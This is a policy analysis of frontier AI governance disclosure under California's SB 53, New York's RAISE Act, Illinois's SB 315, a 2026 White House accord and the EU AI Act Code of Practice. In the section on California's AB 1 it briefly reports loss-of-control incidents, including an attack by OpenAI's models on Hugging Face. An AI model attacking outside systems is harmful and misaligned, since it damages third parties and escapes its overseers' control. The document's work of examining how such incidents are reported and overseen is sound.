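SB 53 requires the channel to be "reasonable" but does not define the word, so other details depend on the company. LawAI warns that in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, could run it. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to make an anonymous report. But if the company identifies and punishes them, they can win a retaliation claim under SB 53 only if they had reasonable cause for that belief.

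Critics argue that late amendments left too many people out of the bill's whistleblower protections. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the protections were narrowed between 2 and 5 September, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the outlet that companies worried about unfair use of the protections and the exposure of trade secrets. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, found the final text disappointing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office did not identify who had been involved.

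The investigation is right that the law's whistleblower protections were narrowed, but it understates what remains. It presents the law as protecting only employees in safety roles, and mostly after harm has occurred, but covered employees can also report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. LawAI explains that California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, and that this now includes violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore be protected if they told the Attorney General that the company had lied about following its framework, but not if they reported a dangerous decision that broke no law.

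Contractors have neither protection. According to the committee's September analysis, this excludes third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who probe models for dangerous behaviour. The gap is a particular problem for outside verification, because a reviewer who finds that a company has misdescribed its safety committee may depend on that company for further work. Luskin (2025) also argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the protections fall short, but credits the law with requiring an internal reporting channel and notice to employees of their rights.

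### What legislators removed

SB 53 became a transparency bill only in July 2025, when Wiener announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The July version would have given campaigners considerably more information than the final law does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which predates the September analysis of the same title, describes that version and the committee's amendments of 16 July.

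| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "Specific detail" on nine topics, none of them internal governance | How the developer "approaches" ten topics, including internal governance practices |
| Launches that pose a catastrophic risk | The reasons for the launch, how the company reached the decision and the limits of its assessments | Summaries of risk assessments, results and other steps taken under the framework |
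| Outside evaluators | Their access, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
| Incident response | Whom the company would notify, and when | How the company approaches identifying and responding to incidents |
| Risk from internal use | Assessments published on the company's website | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
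| Compliance audits | Annual, by a third party, from 2030 | None |

The lost duty to explain risky launches would have been the most useful for judging a governance body. A company's account of how it decided to release a dangerous model would probably have shown who took part, and perhaps whether anyone objected. But the duty would have applied only to launches that posed a catastrophic risk, and a company could have avoided it by concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

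The audits would have checked each year whether a company was following its own framework. The committee chose 2030 to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow. By September legislators had dropped the requirement. The committee's second analysis attributes this and a series of other changes to "opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. The analysis says the audits were in line with expert advice to the governor, and gives no technical reason for removing them.

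Even with the audits, SB 53 would have met item 10 only in part. An auditor could have checked whether a committee held the reviews that the framework promised. If the framework did not mention who could dismiss the committee, the auditor would have had no reason to check who held that power. In December 2026 California lawmakers proposed going further by stationing independent safety auditors inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

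The late changes had mixed effects on what the public can learn about governance. The July bill had no equivalent of paragraph (a)(9), so a developer could have described its tests and safeguards in specific detail without discussing internal governance. When legislators added that topic, they also lowered the level of detail required for the whole framework, and the trade groups thanked them in their letter for requiring less detail.

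SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so campaigners cannot rely on cities to add such requirements where the state left them out.

### How much detail the law should require

Because AI develops quickly, a detailed rule may be out of date before regulators can enforce it, and companies hold much of the expertise needed to write a better one. In their November 2026 report for Carnegie, Ziosi and colleagues make this argument for flexible wording in defense of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, which leaves risk practices to companies and verification to government bodies. Legislators can use the evidence that companies disclose to write better laws. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert advice that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB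 1047. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called the approach "evidence-generating" transparency.

Anthropic made a similar case when it supported the bill. In its letter in the committee's September analysis, it favoured disclosure over "prescriptive technical mandates" and argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Lawfare noted that SB 53 forces transparency on laboratories that had not followed the best practices of companies such as Anthropic. Although the law is flexible, a company that previously published nothing must now publish something.

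Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. They have some stake in the approach, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group behind the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. These ties do not make their argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence that "trust but verify" works.

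ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly concludes that SB 53 has developers disclose their intentions when verified compliance is needed. The analysis's ratings come from its own scoring scheme and carry less weight than its basic observation about audits, which the drafting history confirms.

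The case for flexibility is weak for governance disclosure. A fixed test for biological risks could do harm because the best way to test a model may change within months, whereas the vote needed to dissolve a safety committee does not become obsolete when a new model appears. Companies have different structures, and a law that assumed every developer had a trust would fit few of them. But legislators could have asked questions that any company can answer, such as who makes the final decision on a launch and who can overrule that person.

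### The ten items under SB 53 alone

A company can comply fully with SB 53 without fully answering any of the ten items. The law helps with four of them, though only slightly with items 5 and 8.

| Item | Verdict | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Founding document | Not required | A framework, which need not include or mention a body's charter |
| 2. Members, appointment and removal | Not required | Nothing on who sits on a body or who chooses them |
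| 3. Financial interests and ties | Not required | Nothing on shareholdings or conflicts of interest |
| 4. Decisions it can take or block | Partly required | A description of how reviews form part of decisions on release and extensive internal use, without naming who decides |
| 5. Information it must receive | Slightly covered | Quarterly sharing of internal whistleblower reports with officers and directors; no duty to publish rules on which test results or incidents reach a body |
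| 6. Override, amendment and dissolution | Not required | Publication of material changes to the framework, but not of changes to a separate charter |
| 7. Staff and budget | Not required | Nothing on a body's resources |
| 8. Record of its use of power | Slightly covered | A summary of steps taken under the framework for each released model; nothing public on models that a body blocked |
| 9. Employees' access | Partly required | An anonymous internal channel for covered employees and notice of their rights; no duty to publish the policy or connect the channel to a body outside the board |
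| 10. Outside verification | Not required | The extent of third-party evaluators' involvement in assessing a model, which does not verify facts about a governance body |

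## What New York, Illinois and federal policy add or could take away

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its ten framework topics and its transparency report, so neither state requires a company to publish its safety committee's charter or say who can dismiss the committee's members. But both require large developers to tell the state who owns them, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, which companies must publish with redactions. The main federal addition is a set of voluntary commitments. A future federal law could replace some of the state requirements.

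### New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each framework topic, while the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's published text, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, treats the two states' wording as the same, but the difference could matter for internal governance. "Leadership reviews our safety work" describes an approach, but a company would struggle to defend it as a detailed account. A campaigner can therefore cite New York's wording when asking who conducts the review and what happens if the reviewers object. As in California, though, a company could leave out a trust that has no part in its risk programme.

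From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the developer, or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

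The list of owners covers a small part of item 3, financial interests and ties. It could identify a large investor who would profit from faster releases. It would not have revealed Adam D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras, because Cerebras is OpenAI's supplier and the statement covers only stakes in the developer itself. Ownership also doesn't reliably show who controls a company. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, could sell its whole stake and drop off the list while still controlling the board. Once a company sells shares to the public, the 50 percent threshold could leave its list empty.

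The statute leaves unclear whether the public can see the owners' names. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) does not require it to publish the statements. The RAISE Act does not expressly seal them either. Its exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports and assessments of internal-use risk, but does not mention disclosure statements. Anyone could therefore request a copy, although the office might refuse under a general exception to the public-records law, such as the one for trade secrets. A campaign can also ask the company directly for the statement it filed, which the company could provide with little effort because the document will already exist.

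The RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. But New York uses the same narrow definition of an incident as California, so it will learn of incidents sooner but won't necessarily learn of more.

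The public will not see these reports. They are exempt from the public-records law, as Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) points out, and remain exempt if the office passes them to another agency. The office's own annual reports, due from 1 January 2028, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Campaigners can still use the deadline for reporting incidents to ask, under item 5 (the information a governance body must receive), whether the safety committee gets each incident report when the state does.

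### New York's power to add disclosure rules

The new office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The statute's examples include information about the aftermath of a critical safety incident and the filing of frameworks with the office. None of the examples concerns governance bodies, but the list is not exhaustive.

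Campaigners could use this power to seek disclosure without a new law. They could propose a rule that every framework must name the person or body with the final say on a launch, and anyone who can overrule them. If companies object that the rule goes beyond the statute, the best reply is that the statute already requires a detailed account of launch reviews and internal governance, so the rule would only specify what that account must include. The office does not have to adopt the rule, and a company could challenge it in court.

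The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Campaigns now have an official body to petition, though neither step shows how ambitious DIGIT will be about new rules.

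New York's RAISE Act has no audit requirement and no whistleblower section. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version included a third-party review of a company's safety plan and a ban on firing employees who flagged risks. The final law leaves existing rights in place, so New York employees must rely on general employment law. The Act adds nothing a campaign can use for items 9 and 10, employees' access and outside verification.

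### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois goes furthest on outside verification. Under the text of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

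Under these rules, a company could still hire a sympathetic auditor. Illinois does not license auditors or require a company to change them after a certain number of years. The Act also does not define "financial interest". Owning the developer's shares would clearly count, but a firm that earns much of its income from other work for the developer might argue that it has no such interest. However, the audit report must list the people who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages those conflicts.

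The audit covers internal governance only in part, because the auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The auditor must therefore check any governance promise in the company's framework, but may never examine a committee that the framework does not mention. The same was true of the audits that California dropped.

The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. Of all the provisions in the three state laws, this one comes closest to requiring a check on whether the people in charge of safety have real power. A thorough auditor would ask what those people can stop, what resources they have and who can overrule them, but a less thorough one could just confirm that the company has a head of safety with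 a written job description. Because the provision refers to personnel, an auditor could also reasonably leave out a trust or nonprofit that sits above management.

A campaign could try to close that gap before the first audits begin by asking each company to include its governance body in the auditor's instructions and to let the auditor read the body's charter, removal rules and minutes. The Act would not prevent this, because it sets out what the report must contain but does not limit what else the auditor may examine.

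Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". The grounds for redaction, and the duty to explain each one, are the same as in SB 53. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, but the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

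Illinois authorities may see no more of the audit report than the public does. The company must send its redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. Both can also request access under the Act, but again "with redactions". The Act exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain some, but it does not specify how. If a company removes too much, its stated reasons for the redactions may be the only evidence outsiders can examine.

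The first reports may also be slow to appear. Illinois requires companies to retain auditors from a set date but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30-day publication period starts only when the company receives the report. A company could hire an auditor in January 2028 and publish nothing until late that year or beyond. Campaigners could ask for a delivery date in the audit contract.

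### Other differences in Illinois

Illinois has a 72-hour incident rule like New York's and requires an almost identical disclosure statement, which companies must file from 1 January 2027 and renew every year. The agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed. As in New York, public access to the owners' names is uncertain because the Act's list of confidential records does not mention the statements. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which will make companies easier to compare but reveals nothing more about governance.

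California's SB 53 already requires the anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors that Davis Wright Tremaine cites when it credits Illinois with stronger whistleblower protection than California. For covered employees, Illinois adds only access to the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The Illinois Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Legislators should correct the reference, because employees need to know their reports will stay confidential.

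### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. A White House statement in December listed Elon Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

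The companies promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it breaks into computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
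- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The board committee is a governance body in the sense used here, so the accord addresses authority more directly than SB 53 does. The accord also specifies part of what the committee should hear (item 5). But a committee that must "ensure" the company fixes problems may still lack the power to stop a launch. The commitments also do not set out who appoints the committee's members or what makes them independent.

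The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors' work has no deadline.

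Very little of this has to become public. Trump posted the text of the accord online, but the roadmap is the only item on the December list that companies agreed to announce. They did not promise to name their auditors, publish audit findings or identify the members of the board committee. Unless companies publish those findings, people cannot judge the audits, though the accord says its controls and audits will give the public confidence in the technology.

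Campaigners can still use the deadlines. By February 2027 each company should have an auditor, a contract setting out the auditor's work and a board committee that has met or is about to. A campaign could ask for the auditor's name, the scope of the contract, the committee's members and the date of its first meeting. A company that has kept its promises could answer without changing its structure, so a refusal would be some evidence, though not conclusive, that it has not kept them. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk management would probably also apply to a large developer that falsely claimed an independent auditor was checking its safety controls.

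### Attempts to override state laws

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act barely a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would generally need an act of Congress or a court ruling to displace the three state laws.

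The administration has promoted a comprehensive federal law as an alternative to separate state rules. According to DLA Piper, two federal legislators, one from each party, had released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act by July 2026. The draft is an early text for comment and imposes no duties. If enacted, it would require large frontier developers to hire auditing organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. Licensing would address a weakness in Illinois's law, which lets a company choose any auditor that meets a few general conditions.

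New York was registering developers in November 2026, and in December California's attorney general co-sponsored two bills that would extend the state's rules. Campaigners who rely on a state requirement should still check on the day they write whether Congress or a court has changed its status.

Illinois's audit requirement is particularly vulnerable to federal preemption because companies have not yet had to comply with it. A federal law modelled on the White House accord could require an outside audit without requiring companies to publish it. If that law displaced Illinois's before the first redacted audit report came out, companies would never have to publish one.

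Illinois's statute also allows developers to comply by meeting a federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its requirements on incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The Act does not specifically require an equivalent federal audit to be public. Campaigners should argue that it must be, because otherwise a company could use this option to keep its audit report private. New York has a similar provision, but it applies only to incident reports.

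### California's AB 1 and SB 27

Two California bills introduced on 7 December 2026 would strengthen the state's rules. One of them, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 and station safety auditors inside AI companies. In her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she argues that the public learned about recent loss-of-control incidents largely because companies chose to report them. She says it is unclear whether any of these incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report.

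| Subject | SB 53 now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Outside oversight | Companies describe how they use third parties | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk; a wider definition of an incident |
| Risk assessment | Companies describe their approach | Companies must assess frontier models before internal use and before release |
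| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Size of model | More than 10^26 training operations | A threshold of 10^25 |

The figure for model size comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports both bills. The new spending test would also cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

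State-assigned evaluators would be more independent than Illinois's auditors, because a company could not choose a lenient one. They would also work inside the company and could see how it makes decisions, while an Illinois auditor may arrive after those decisions are made. But Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention publishing the evaluators' findings, and it focuses on models and incidents. AB 1 could therefore give the state much better information about a company while leaving the public without its safety committee's charter, members' interests or voting rules. Campaigners who support the bill could ask for an amendment requiring evaluators to publish a summary of their findings and confirm who has the final say on a launch.

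SB 27, by Josh Becker, would mainly regulate what companies do rather than what they disclose. Mowshowitz describes limits on the share of computing power a company can devote to AI research and development, minimum spending on safety and security, and a delay before a new model can help develop its successors. The bill could also cap how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon favours AB 1 but worries about SB 27 using a fraction of computing power as a limit.

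The state's Department of Justice formally backs both bills, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1. Their final form is still hard to predict. SB 53, for example, lost its audit provisions late in the process. Until legislators pass AB 1 and the governor signs it, a company cannot reasonably cite the bill as a reason not to answer a campaign's questions.

### What applies when, through 2028

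A company may respond to a demand by pointing to a law that is about to apply. The calendar shows when that response would become accurate and how much the public could see. The dates hold only if neither Congress nor a court displaces the state laws. The date for the two California bills is the usual starting date for a law signed in 2027.

| Date | What begins or falls due | What the public will see |
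|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord (voluntary): internal safety team, outside auditor and roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap; companies have not promised to publish the rest |
| 1 January 2027 | New York: frameworks, transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports and disclosure statements | Frameworks, transparency reports and a list of companies that have filed; access to owners' names is uncertain |
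| 1 January 2027 | Illinois: transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports, disclosure statements and whistleblower protections | Transparency reports and a list of companies that have filed; access to owners' names is uncertain |
| From 1 January 2027 | California: annual state reports on incidents and whistleblowing | Anonymised and aggregated information at most |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord (voluntary): minimum internal standards, and a board committee meeting if the company achieves its aim | Nothing promised |
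| August 2027 | European Union: general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act | Some documents; others go only to the AI Office |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois: frameworks and the duty to retain an auditor every year | Frameworks at once; a summary and redacted audit report within 30 days of the company receiving the report |
| From 1 January 2028 | New York: annual reports by DIGIT | Anonymised and aggregated information about incidents |
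| 1 January 2028 | California: usual starting date for AB 1 and SB 27, if they become law in 2027 | Depends on the final texts |
| During 2028 or later | Illinois: first completed audits, with no fixed deadline | Redacted reports, including an assessment of senior safety staff's authority |

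## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice make public

Developers report more about who is in charge of safety under the EU's rules than under SB 53, but most of this information goes to the AI Office, which keeps it confidential. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act bind every developer in their scope, and the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance with them.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

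Article 53 covers developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists their duties. Each developer must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Only the training summary has to be public.

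According to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the Code, the AI Office receives the technical documentation only if it asks, and its request must state a legal basis and a purpose. Companies that build on a model receive a separate part of the documentation. If they need more information to understand the model, a signatory must normally provide it within 14 days. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require them to publish it. Open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

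None of this concerns governance. A training summary may help a newspaper find out whether a company trained a model on its articles, but it won't show who approved that model's release.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The article doesn't mention boards or committees, and it doesn't require developers to publish anything. The EU's rules on internal authority are in the Code.

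### Who is responsible for risk

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its governance rules are in the safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of California's frontier AI framework. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must explain how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, how it approves changes to the document, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed with a model.

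Measure 8.1 defines four responsibilities. The Code presumes that a company has met the measure if it assigns them in the following way, adjusted to the risks of its models:

- Oversight. A committee of the board, or an independent council or board, oversees the company's risk management.
- Ownership. Executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates.
- Support and monitoring. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks the risk work. This person must not also run research or product development.
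- Assurance. Someone such as a head of internal audit reports to the board or independent body on whether the risk management is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The Code of Practice is far more specific than SB 53's "internal governance practices". A signatory that follows the Code's governance model has to identify a body that oversees risk, and it can't put the head of product in charge of monitoring the product's risks.

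The measure still leaves out most of what a campaign would want to know about that body. A committee can "oversee" risk management without being able to stop a launch. The Code says outside evaluators are independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it doesn't define an "independent" council or board. A company with several governance bodies may not have to describe them all. Anthropic, for example, could assign oversight to a committee of its board and leave the trust that elects directors out of its description.

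The European Commission's October 2026 study of these rules draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A campaign can ask a signatory whether it has completed the checklist and whether it will publish the result. The checklist's items are recommendations, so a company could decline without breaking the Code.

Measure 8.2 requires that these people and bodies have resources "appropriate" for the risks. State law has no equivalent. But the Code doesn't require the company to report any figures, so a company could tell the AI Office that its safety committee is well resourced without saying how many people work for it.

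### How the company decided to launch

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must write a Safety and Security Model Report. Most of the report covers tests and safeguards, but Measure 7.2 also requires the company to describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This requirement applies even to launches the company considers safe, unlike the similar one that California's legislators dropped from SB 53. The full explanation goes to the AI Office instead of the public.

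Suppose a safety committee asks for a two-month delay and the chief executive launches the model anyway. A complete description of the decision would include the committee's objection, but the company might write only that the committee reviewed the model and management approved its release. The AI Office could then ask for more, because signatories must keep track of key risk management decisions and provide that information on request.

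A company should send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer, but must send an interim report without delay. That interim report must include the company's reasons for proceeding, so the AI Office gets the part most relevant to governance first.

A company doesn't have to write a Model Report for a model it never releases. If a committee permanently blocks a model, the decision may appear only in the company's own records, and the AI Office would have to know enough to ask for them.

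Signatories must also review their Frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. The review must identify any time the company departed from its Framework and give the reasons, so it could be one of the best sources on whether management ignores the company's safety procedures. However, the Code requires companies to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates, and doesn't mention sending the review.

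### Employees and outside evaluators

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives examples. In one, the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, perhaps by publishing it on its website. In another, the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, a signatory can keep its policy private without necessarily breaking the Code. Campaigners can still point out that the Code, which experts drafted, presents publication as good practice.

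The example on retaliation covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company. That would include contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Enforceable protection comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to reports of violations of the Act. The experts who led the chapter's drafting thought existing legal protections were limited and urged the AI Office to open its own reporting channel.

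People who work with a developer can now report violations anonymously through an AI Office channel, while the office's two complaint routes require a name, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. The Code doesn't guarantee employees a way to reach their own company's safety committee.

The Code is stronger on outside evaluation. After releasing a model, a signatory must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to it, and must publish the criteria for choosing them. It can't usually delay the publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, so the public could learn something the company would have preferred to keep quiet. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what should count as a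 qualified and independent evaluator. But these evaluators test models and don't examine governance matters such as committee charters or who can dismiss a director.

### The condition on publication

Measure 10.2 is the Code's main rule on public disclosure. It requires a signatory to publish "a summarised version" of its Framework and Model Reports, and of any updates to them, but only if and "insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

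The word "if" makes the duty to publish conditional, and "insofar as" limits how much a company must publish. The measure doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the company makes the first judgment and the AI Office can challenge it. The measure also sets no deadline for publishing.

The Code's introductory text calls for each measure to be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and recognises the importance of involving civil society and academic researchers. Outsiders can find mistakes in a risk assessment only if they can read it. A company would therefore be reading the Code too narrowly if it argued that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full documents and can assess the risks itself.

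The Code's wording also provides an argument for publishing governance information. Its glossary counts governance arrangements, along with safety and security measures, among the "mitigations" that reduce systemic risk. If a company relies on a safety committee to reduce risk, outsiders need to know the committee's powers to judge whether it can do so.

The rest of the measure weakens this argument. At a minimum, a published Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the company's "safety and security mitigations". This minimum leaves out governance mitigations, which are a separate category in the glossary. The measure sets no minimum content for a published Framework. A signatory could therefore summarise its risk thresholds and safeguards without naming the committee that oversees risk or explaining how it decided to launch a model.

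Companies may also remove material if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. SB 53 requires a company to describe and justify its redactions, but Measure 10.2 does not. If a summary doesn't mention a committee's powers, a reader can't tell whether the company removed them as commercially sensitive or the committee has none.

The Code also waives the publication requirement for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one whose risks a developer has already assessed and reported to the AI Office. A substantially more capable model should rarely qualify. A company can withhold its Framework on this ground only if all its models qualify.

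### The contrast with California

| EU document | What it can reveal about governance | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Nothing | The published summary | The full summary |
| Technical documentation | Almost nothing | The parts it requests | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| Safety and Security Framework | Who oversees, owns, monitors and checks systemic risk | The unredacted text, within five business days of approval | A summary, if necessary for assessing or reducing risk |
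| Model Report | How the company decided to proceed | The full text, apart from anything national security law requires it to remove | A summary, on the same condition |
| Records of key decisions | When a committee intervened or was overruled | The records it requests | Nothing |

SB 53 requires less information about authority, but it makes every large frontier developer publish its framework. The EU's condition on publication therefore matters most for developers outside the California law, such as a European company with an advanced model and less than $500 million in revenue. A company covered by both could write one detailed framework for everyone, or publish a short account of its governance for California and send the AI Office a fuller one. Campaigners can ask whether the two accounts differ and request the fuller description of responsibilities, which is already written and should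 contain few details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

One argument for the European approach is that a company may describe a weak committee more honestly to a regulator than to the public. The AI Office can also compare unredacted documents from several companies. But the AI Act requires the office to protect confidential business information, and the EU's general rules on access to documents let the Commission refuse requests that would harm commercial interests or an investigation.

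### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller, and the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. The experts who led its drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such developers.

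Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its partial signature doesn't change its governance commitments, because those on responsibilities, resources and publication are all in the chapter it signed.

Meta had still not signed the Code of Practice by late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories as of early 2026.

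Articles 53 and 55 still bind companies that refuse to sign the Code, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must demonstrate compliance through other means. Since neither article mentions oversight committees, Meta doesn't have to adopt the Code's four responsibilities or publish a summary under Measure 10.2, but it may still have to give the AI Office similar information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, concludes from the first information requests that the office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A campaign could ask Meta what other means of compliance it uses and who oversees them. Meta has promised an independent board committee under the White House accord, so it can't reasonably reply that it has no such body to describe.

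Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But a signature shows only what a company has promised to do, not, for example, what powers its safety committee has, and even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

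On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict market access and seek fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts those fines at up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. A Commission official had told Soares that the office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

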